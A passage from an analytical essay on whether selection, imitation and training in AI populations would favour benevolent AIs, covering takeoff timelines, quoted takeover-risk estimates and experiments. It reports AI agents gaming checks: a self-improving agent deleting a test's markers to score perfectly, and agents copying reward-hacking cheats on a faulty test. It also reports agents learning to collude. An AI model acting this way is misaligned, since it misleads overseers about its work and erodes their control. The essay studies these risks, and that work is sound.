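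An AI could likewise keep emergency plans and use them only when it received a warning. If this reduced its growth by 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, it would need to survive disasters only about 5 per cent better than its rivals. That would make some kinds of wisdom much easier to select. But the AI would need a warning, and some kinds of wise conduct have to begin before any warning comes. For example, an AI that has broken its agreements for years can't become a trusted ally on the day it needs help.

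### How long slight kindness would last

The same arithmetic applies to an AI that spends a small share of its resources on people and gets nothing back. Its odds against an otherwise identical AI halve after about 0.69/c generations, where c is the share of growth it gives up.

| Growth given up per generation | Generations for the odds to halve | Three months each | One hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
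| 1% | 69 | 17 years | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 690 | 170 years | 29 days |
| One millionth | 690,000 | 170,000 years | 79 years |

This supports Christiano's expectation that selection would have almost no effect on very slight kindness. Even if each generation lasted an hour, a kind AI that gave up a millionth of its growth would take about a human lifetime to lose half its odds.

Selection would be just as slow to produce kindness that brought only a tiny advantage. If the number of kind AIs grew one millionth faster per generation than the number of other AIs, kind AIs would need 6.9 million generations to go from 1 in 1,000 to half the population. So slight kindness could last a long time if developers built it in, but people couldn't count on selection to produce it.

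Kindness could also disappear without selection against it. If 1 per cent of kind AIs built unkind successors by mistake in each generation, and no unkind AI built a kind one, the share of kind AIs would halve in 69 generations. In the Price equation, this loss belongs to the transmission term. The figure of one millionth also assumes that protecting people continues to take few resources, which it wouldn't in Greenblatt's example of boiling oceans.

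### Learning and search are faster than selection

AIs can also improve without waiting for better types to outgrow worse ones. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways in which a population can adjust to a new environment:

- In Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its behaviour, and the population changes only because better-suited lineages grow faster.
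- In Lamarckian evolution, a lineage also learns and passes on what it has learned.
- In agent-directed evolution, an AI also produces variants of itself, and an evaluator picks the best one before learning begins.

Individuals in the model bet on which of two states the world will be in, and only those that bet correctly reproduce. A lineage whose members all bet the same way would die out the first time they were wrong. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members betting on each state equals that state's probability.

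At the start, the probability of one state rises from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already bets in the new proportions, while the rest keep to the old ones. The old behaviour reduces log growth by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081 per generation

Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations to see how long each process took to remove 99 per cent of the population's lost growth.

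| Process | Average number of generations | Time at three months each |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 36 years |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 5.5 years |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 | 1.5 years |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 | 1 year |

Darwinian evolution is slow here because the better-suited lineage is rare at first. By the same reasoning, it needs about ln(10,000)/0.081, or 114, generations just to become common. Learning avoids this wait because the badly suited lineage can improve its behaviour. In these simulations, it closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation. Search adds variants that each close a random fraction of the gap, up to a half.

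In the long run, agent-directed evolution is always faster than Lamarckian evolution, but Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution only if learning closes enough of the gap in each generation. With these figures, it has to close more than 7.8 per cent. If it closed only 1 per cent, Lamarckian evolution would take 223 generations to remove 99 per cent of the lost growth, which is longer than selection alone would take.

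The model also assumes that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator can tell which one is best. These assumptions are more realistic for skill than for wisdom. A developer can find out in minutes whether a program works, but may have to wait decades to see how an AI behaves in a real crisis. Simulated crises could help if the AI behaved the same way in a real one. Otherwise, AIs might improve their skills by search while their wisdom improved only at the pace of selection.

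### Moving faster towards the wrong target

Search becomes a problem when the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour. In another version of the model, an AI keeps improving by the evaluator's measure but never reaches the best behaviour, and producing more variants only makes it reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

Suppose the right proportion is 60 per cent but the evaluator rewards 55 per cent. With one variant per generation, the AI would get very close to 55 per cent in about six generations and then stay there. A lineage that used the right proportion would grow faster, but only by about 0.005 per generation. It would need about 1,800 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population, which is 450 years if each generation lasts three months. If the evaluator's mistake were smaller, selection would correct it even more slowly.

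In the model, a small mistake does little harm because it hardly slows the AIs' growth. But a mistake that barely affects the AIs could still kill people. Selection also corrects behaviour towards whatever produces the fastest growth, which may not be what people wanted.

Lo and Zhao describe a real case in which search exploited a bad measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own coding agents, used a test to detect agents that falsely reported using a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test relied on. Lo and Zhao recommend independent checks on such systems. They also think developers may need to slow or suspend self-improvement if AIs change faster than people can assess their safety.

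### Foresight without selection

An optimist can reply that a superintelligence wouldn't need to wait for selection. People buy fire insurance even though evolution never selected them for it. A superintelligence could likewise work out that backups would let it survive disasters 20 times as well as its rivals, and start making them immediately. AIs might then become wise as soon as they became intelligent, before any disaster had removed the careless ones.

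This is a good reply about prudence, but it doesn't extend to benevolence. As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, an AI would use its wisdom to pursue the aims it already has. If it predicted that kind AIs would be the most successful ones in a million years, it would have a reason to copy their methods or get rid of them early, but not to start caring about people.

Foresight also makes little difference to an AI that doesn't care about the distant future. Suppose an AI values each generation 10 per cent less than the one before. It would value a benefit 50 generations away about 0.5 per cent as much as the same benefit now, so it could predict a disaster that far off perfectly and still decide not to prepare for it.

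Developers may not immediately get AIs that plan far ahead. *long term planning is hard but maybe not super hard* argues that training usually relies on short-term feedback, which a system can satisfy without planning far ahead. But once an AI that does plan far ahead begins to improve itself, it will tend to preserve that trait, whereas a short-term planner won't care how far ahead its successors plan. Long-term planning could therefore be rare at first and then hard to remove. An AI that preserved it would have the same reason to preserve its aims, good or bad.

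Planning too far ahead can also be a mistake. *Against long term thinking* describes a computer that plays the board game kalah by looking eight moves ahead before each move. It gains control of the board while trying to score a few points, and by the time the end of the game is within eight moves, it is in a position to win. If control of the world is decided similarly during takeoff, AIs that plan ten years ahead could beat AIs that plan for centuries. Morse's ruthless systems, which may have the advantage over about ten years, would then win before loving ones could benefit from their longer horizons.

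### Hanson on long views

The economist Robin Hanson expects that, if competition continues, it will eventually produce agents that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and that these agents will dominate. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he describes history as a competition to control the distant future in which almost nobody has planned for it. Predators planned ahead for parts of a chase, and farmers learned to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations today can manage modest plans lasting a few years, but usually fail at much longer ones.

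Hanson thinks this would be very good, because people now neglect the future and tolerate avoidable risks of extinction. He also thinks people could speed it up. One obstacle is that planners may lose their careers if a five-year plan fails, but may have retired before anyone finds out that their fifty-year plan was bad. Hanson suggests rewarding accurate long-range forecasts through prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. He also suggests freeing some organisations from tight human control and selecting those that take longer views, though he has misgivings about powerful organisations whose preferences differ from those of people alive at the time.

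Research on investors suggests that such selection can be very slow. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets (2008)* models a market in which some investors have accurate beliefs about economic growth and others don't. If the investors are otherwise alike, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose out, but calculations with realistic figures show this takes an extremely long time. If investors differ even slightly in patience or attitude to risk, one with badly wrong beliefs can come to dominate the market. Similarly, a patient AI with mistaken ideas might outlast a wiser but less patient one.

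Long views might also make AIs less kind. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson argues that anyone who cares about the distant future has to pay close attention to competition, because small disadvantages add up. A company with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive another year, but is less likely to survive for decades. If helping people reduced an AI's growth by 1 per cent per generation, it would be about 10 per cent smaller than an otherwise identical rival after 10 generations, but more than 99 per cent smaller after 500. An AI might therefore accept the loss if it looked only 10 generations ahead, but stop helping if it looked 500 ahead.

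Greenblatt argued that a patient AI can handle this sort of problem by competing now and pursuing its other aims later. That works for an AI that wants to make paperclips, since it can make them in a thousand years, but not for one that wants to protect people alive today, because they will be dead by then.

### How soon humans could lose control

Whether these times are too long depends on how soon people could lose control of AI. Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, and *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AIs pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

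A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the next year alone closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. Constantin notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he had just joined.

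These are one expert's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. According to Constantin, Christiano changed his mind partly because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

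Three years is enough for 12 AI generations if each lasts three months, but only three if each lasts a year. For a benevolent type to go from 1 in 1,000 to half the population in 12 generations, it would have to leave about 78 per cent more descendants than its rivals in every generation. With only three generations, it would have to leave ten times as many in each. If generations lasted an hour, an advantage of 0.03 per cent would be enough, but if AIs were redesigning themselves every hour, takeoff would probably already be under way.

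The wise type in the earlier example would do worse. There is a 78 per cent chance of no disaster in those 12 generations, in which case the wise type's odds would fall by almost half.

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a post from October 2025, allows more time. It grants several optimistic assumptions, including that superintelligence is somewhat nice, that defences stop dangerous AIs from growing out of control, and that AIs agree to protect the Earth. Its author still guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later, and considers 80 years very unrealistic.

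The post argues that if even one lineage of AIs wants to spread as fast as possible, it will grow while unclaimed resources remain and then start taking what others have. The author compares this to playing *Factorio*, a computer game about building factories on an alien planet. When the only oil they could find lay under a native colony, they spent a long time looking for another source. An equally considerate AI would fall behind one that just took the oil.

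Selection could plausibly work this fast. With generations of three months, the post's range of 10 to 80 years is 40 to 320 generations. An expansionist type could go from 1 in 1,000 to half the population in 40 generations if its log growth per generation were about 0.17 higher than that of the rest of the population, or in 320 generations if it were about 0.02 higher. The post's author didn't calculate the range this way, though, and admits to a great deal of uncertainty.

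The author thinks superintelligent AIs could probably agree to stop this kind of competition, as Tyre hopes, but they might not do so in time. If AIs think and change hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, a delay of one calendar year would give them centuries or millennia of their own time to evolve. By then, the most powerful AIs might no longer care about anything an agreement would protect.

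## What experiments with AI populations show

The calculations so far assumed the size of each trait's advantage. Researchers have begun to observe selection directly, by copying AI agents or simple programs with small variations and recording which ones spread. In other experiments, agents learn from one another, or researchers track how training changes a single model. None of these experiments involves anything like a superintelligence.

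### A market that selected for wrong answers

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI agents compete at arithmetic. The agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply and subtract five-digit numbers. Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

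When an agent went bankrupt, Claude wrote a system prompt for its replacement by varying that of one of the five most profitable survivors. Agents therefore inherited prompts, and their fitness depended on staying solvent and making a profit.

In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. A third version had no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. The researchers ran each version ten times.

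| Version | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market with fines, an agent that answered 37 per cent of questions correctly would lose 215 units per round on average and go bankrupt in about five rounds. An agent needed 80 per cent accuracy to break even. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy made no difference to an agent's income. By the end, prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy still collapsed, because the model does sums by writing out the steps, and agents that wrote less made more mistakes.

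The agents didn't know the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have planned this. Selection for one trait changed another trait linked to it. Benevolence could rise or fall in the same way. For example, if AIs that check whether they are harming anyone use more tokens, customers who buy the cheapest AI would select against checking.

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the version with random replacement, which had no selection, so such experiments need a control. The rise may have happened because Claude tended to add helpful advice when it rewrote prompts. In the Price equation, changes caused by rewriting belong to the transmission term. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, but rewriting may explain part of the improvement in the market with fines. It can't explain the collapse in the other market, where accuracy fell.

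The agents never interacted, so the experiment doesn't test cooperation, and it provides no evidence about motives. But it does show that AIs can become less useful to people without anyone intending it. Selection could still have such side effects after takeoff, though the particular links between traits might change. For example, a model that could multiply five-digit numbers without writing out the steps would save tokens and stay accurate.

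An older experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), described by Pilgrim and colleagues, did test cooperation. Language-model agents played a donor game, in which a player can give up resources so that another player gains. After each of ten generations, the top half of the agents survived and advised new agents, which then devised their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o.

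Those models are now far out of date, but the same rule of selection evidently produced opposite results in different models. The experiment also never replaced agents at random for comparison, so the changes might have come from the way agents passed on advice. Even where cooperation increased, the agents were helping only one another, because the game included no humans.

### Programs that stopped stealing

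*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) started with much simpler individuals: 16,384 programs, each 32 random bytes of machine code. In every round, pairs of programs ran in a shared memory where each could overwrite the other. There was no command for reproduction, so a program left offspring only if it had evolved code that copied itself over its partner. In the basic version, the researchers set no fitness score.

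Each program received 24 units of energy per round and used 1 for every instruction. Programs with more energy ran faster. Programs could also steal energy, but they kept only 80 per cent of what they took, and the rest disappeared. Suppose copying requires 11 instructions, which is enough for an efficient program, and each theft removes 10 units. A program's energy then changes as follows.

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
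|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | +3 |
| Program steals | +21 | +11 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Stealing stayed rare even though the programs had no memory of earlier partners and, in the basic version, met at random, which ruled out reciprocity and reputation.

Jha and colleagues attribute this to the link between energy and reproduction. When both programs in a pair steal, they waste energy and slow down, so mutations are more likely to ruin them before they finish copying themselves. Programs that don't steal build up reserves and run faster in later rounds. In one recorded encounter, such a program overwrote one that was stealing before the theft was complete.

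Waste alone doesn't explain the result. In another set of runs, the researchers made stealing easier to evolve and let thieves keep between 25 and 95 per cent of the energy they stole. Thieves made up 17 to 21 per cent of the population, with no clear trend as the share they kept changed. Timing seems to matter too. In a simplified model, thieves took over if the energy from a theft helped them win the right to reproduce in the same encounter, but cooperators took over if energy from before the encounter decided who reproduced.

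When energy was unevenly distributed, populations whose programs met at random stayed simple and low in energy, while programs that met only their neighbours evolved more complex code and kept more energy. When the researchers let programs earn energy by doing sums, the programs came to favour a harder task that rewarded both partners over an easier one that rewarded only the program that solved it.

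These results support Hall's and Millidge's claim that cooperation can evolve without a kind designer. They are more encouraging than those from Tierra, where cheats invaded the cooperative programs. But Jha and colleagues warn that cooperation here doesn't mean harmlessness. A program that never steals still reproduces by erasing its partner. Its restraint may even benefit its offspring, which take over the partner's memory and probably any energy left there. Similarly, an AI could carefully conserve the world's resources while replacing the people who use them.

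The result might apply to superintelligences that would waste energy by fighting one another. It is less likely to apply to how they treat humans, because a thief in the experiment always risked meeting a partner that could overwrite it, and humans would pose no such threat to a superintelligence.

### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Agents can also change without reproducing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and main analysis of each in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. Their instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test.

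Vaid tested agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, first alone and then in teams with a shared record of each member's work. When they worked alone, 7 per cent of the agents cheated. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent after seeing only honest work. The other OpenAI models tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

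Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, but they can learn the method even from a rejected one.

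Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate's warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, but 82 per cent cheated if it was already recorded as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But in networks that worked on a different problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

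This was imitation rather than natural selection, because the models' weights stayed the same and cheating agents didn't leave more copies of themselves than honest ones did. The effect depended on what an agent could see. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

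Imitation, training and selection can all make a behaviour more common, but the change lasts for different reasons.

| Process | What changes | How the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | What an agent does after seeing others | The example stays in its conversation, notes or shared records |
| Training | A model's weights | Later copies use the new weights |
| Selection | Which variants make up the population | Successful variants keep leaving copies |

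Whether imitation counts as selection depends partly on definitions. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies the Price equation to culture and counts anyone who acquires a trait by imitation as a descendant of the person they imitated. By that definition, agents that cheated in Vaid's teams did have descendants. But counting descendants this way would measure how readily agents copy a cheat, not whether AIs that cheat gain more computing power.

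Imitation could also lead to the other two processes. A company might train its next model on accepted work that contains cheats, or keep whichever team scores highest. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter shared memories or training data cause lasting misalignment.

Imitation matters for takeoff because it can be much faster than selection. An AI that got away with harming people could influence others as soon as they saw what it had done. Good conduct might spread this way too, but perhaps only if it succeeded. When agents saw that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14 per cent cheated, while none did when the record was empty.

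### Agents that learn from experience

Agents can also learn from their own results. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to use a coding tool for mathematics. They then gave it easy problems that it could solve without the tool and added its results to its instructions. Over five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57 to 17 per cent, and its accuracy on them fell from 59 to 45 per cent. It ended up less accurate than a version without the extra training, whose accuracy fell only from 55 to 50 per cent.

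Han and colleagues describe this as drift towards self-interest, but it may have been a bad habit. An agent lost 0.5 units more by using the tool than by doing without it, and earned 5 for a correct answer to a hard problem. On hard problems, the tool was worth using whenever it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. If it usually did, the agents were hurting themselves as well as their users by not using it.

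In another test, eight agents decided separately whether to collude. If enough colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent, and otherwise it shrank by 20 per cent. Agents that refused kept the same capital. Because gains and losses compound, colluding increases capital in the long run only if it succeeds more than about 55 per cent of the time.

When collusion needed only four participants to succeed, training reduced the initial collusion rate from 77 to 36 per cent, but the rate rose again over three rounds as agents saw that collusion worked. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures pushed the rate down, often almost to zero.

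These agents became better at cooperating by abandoning what people had trained them to do, so the test is evidence against treating cooperation among AIs as a sign that they will benefit humans. As in Vaid's experiments, the agents changed because of information they could see, and no agents were copied or selected. After takeoff, the results might still apply to AIs that learned from experience, but a more capable AI might notice that easy problems are a poor guide to hard ones.

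### How long good conduct could last

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) combines learning and selection in a mathematical model. The results below are theoretical. The paper also includes experiments with small neural networks, but these don't show that deployed language models work the same way.

In each generation of the model, the environment rewards either completing a task or following a rule of conduct, and only copies that did the rewarded thing reproduce. If people reward the rule in 20 per cent of generations, a lineage that always puts the task first would die out after five generations on average, even though it would do best in a test environment that rewards only results. As in Lo and Zhao's betting model, the fastest-growing lineage divides its copies in proportion to how often each behaviour is rewarded, so 20 per cent of them follow the rule.

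An AI could learn this proportion by keeping count. Suppose it meets a certain situation n times, and people reward the rule every time. It then moves to an environment that rewards only the task. If it began with no preference, the share of its copies that break the rule after k more occasions is

(k + 1)/(n + k + 2)

This reaches one half when k equals n, so an AI with ten times as much good experience takes ten times as long to turn. But some copies break the rule much earlier. If an evaluator checks one copy on each occasion, the chance of seeing a violation on the kth occasion is roughly k/n. These chances add up to about k²/(2n). The evaluator is more likely than not to have seen a violation once the total passes ln 2, or about 0.69, which happens when k is about √(1.39n).

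| Occasions on which people rewarded the rule | Occasions until half the copies break it | Occasions until the evaluator has probably seen a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

If the evaluator checked 100 copies each time, the last figure would fall from 37 to about 4. AIs that forget would also start breaking the rule sooner. If each new experience moved an AI's behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever had just earned a reward, half its copies would break the rule after at most seven occasions, however long people had rewarded good conduct before.

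A built-in prohibition would avoid this problem because later experience couldn't undo it. But if the prohibition were mistaken, experience couldn't correct it either.

The model applies directly to whether AIs would benefit humans, because people choose what to reward. It includes no assumptions about motives, so a copy could follow the rule without caring about anyone. If people lost control of the rewards during takeoff, AIs would learn whatever the new environment rewarded, and good early experience would only delay the change.

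### Which traits training makes more common

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's traits more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it to replace verbal arguments about which traits training favours with quantities that researchers can measure and test.

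The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, because an AI that works out what its grader rewards can use the same approach everywhere. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can favour reward-seeking even if it is very rare at first.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related method, borrowed from population genetics, for predicting how behaviours spread in training. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and training reinforces those that score above average. With each batch of attempts, the logarithm of a behaviour's weight in the model increases by

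a constant × the share of attempts that show the behaviour × their average advantage in score

A behaviour that appears in half the attempts and has an advantage of 0.1 gains five times as much per batch as one that appears in 1 per cent of attempts and has an advantage of 1.

This makes a behaviour's starting share much more important than it is in simple selection. If its advantage stayed the same, a behaviour that starts in 1 in 1,000 attempts would take roughly ten times as long to reach half of all attempts as one that starts in 1 in 100. Rare kindness might therefore spread very slowly even if training rewarded it, which gives developers a reason to make good behaviour common before reinforcement learning begins. That wouldn't guarantee it stays common, since the report also found that reinforcement learning can greatly change how common a behaviour is.

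The evidence on whether training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Earlier in 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader would reward one thing while their users or other authorities wanted another. Versions with more reinforcement learning more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or on how developers train it.

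These studies come closest to testing motives. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A model can do either without the other. For example, a model might consider cheating on a test, decide the grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem honestly. It would then behave just like a model that never thought of cheating. Vaid's experiments measured reward-hacking, so they can't show whether the honest agents had good motives.

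Developers can also reward benevolent behaviour directly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained models for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, and found broad improvements on tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien repeated the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B. It improved on kinds of problems it hadn't been trained on, and it resisted prompts meant to give it a bad character. Their results for other models were much weaker, which they think may be because their training data were not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

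This is the most direct evidence here that people can make AIs behave better towards them, but the improvement came from training that people designed to produce it. An AI that trained its own successors could use the same method to give them whatever traits it preferred.
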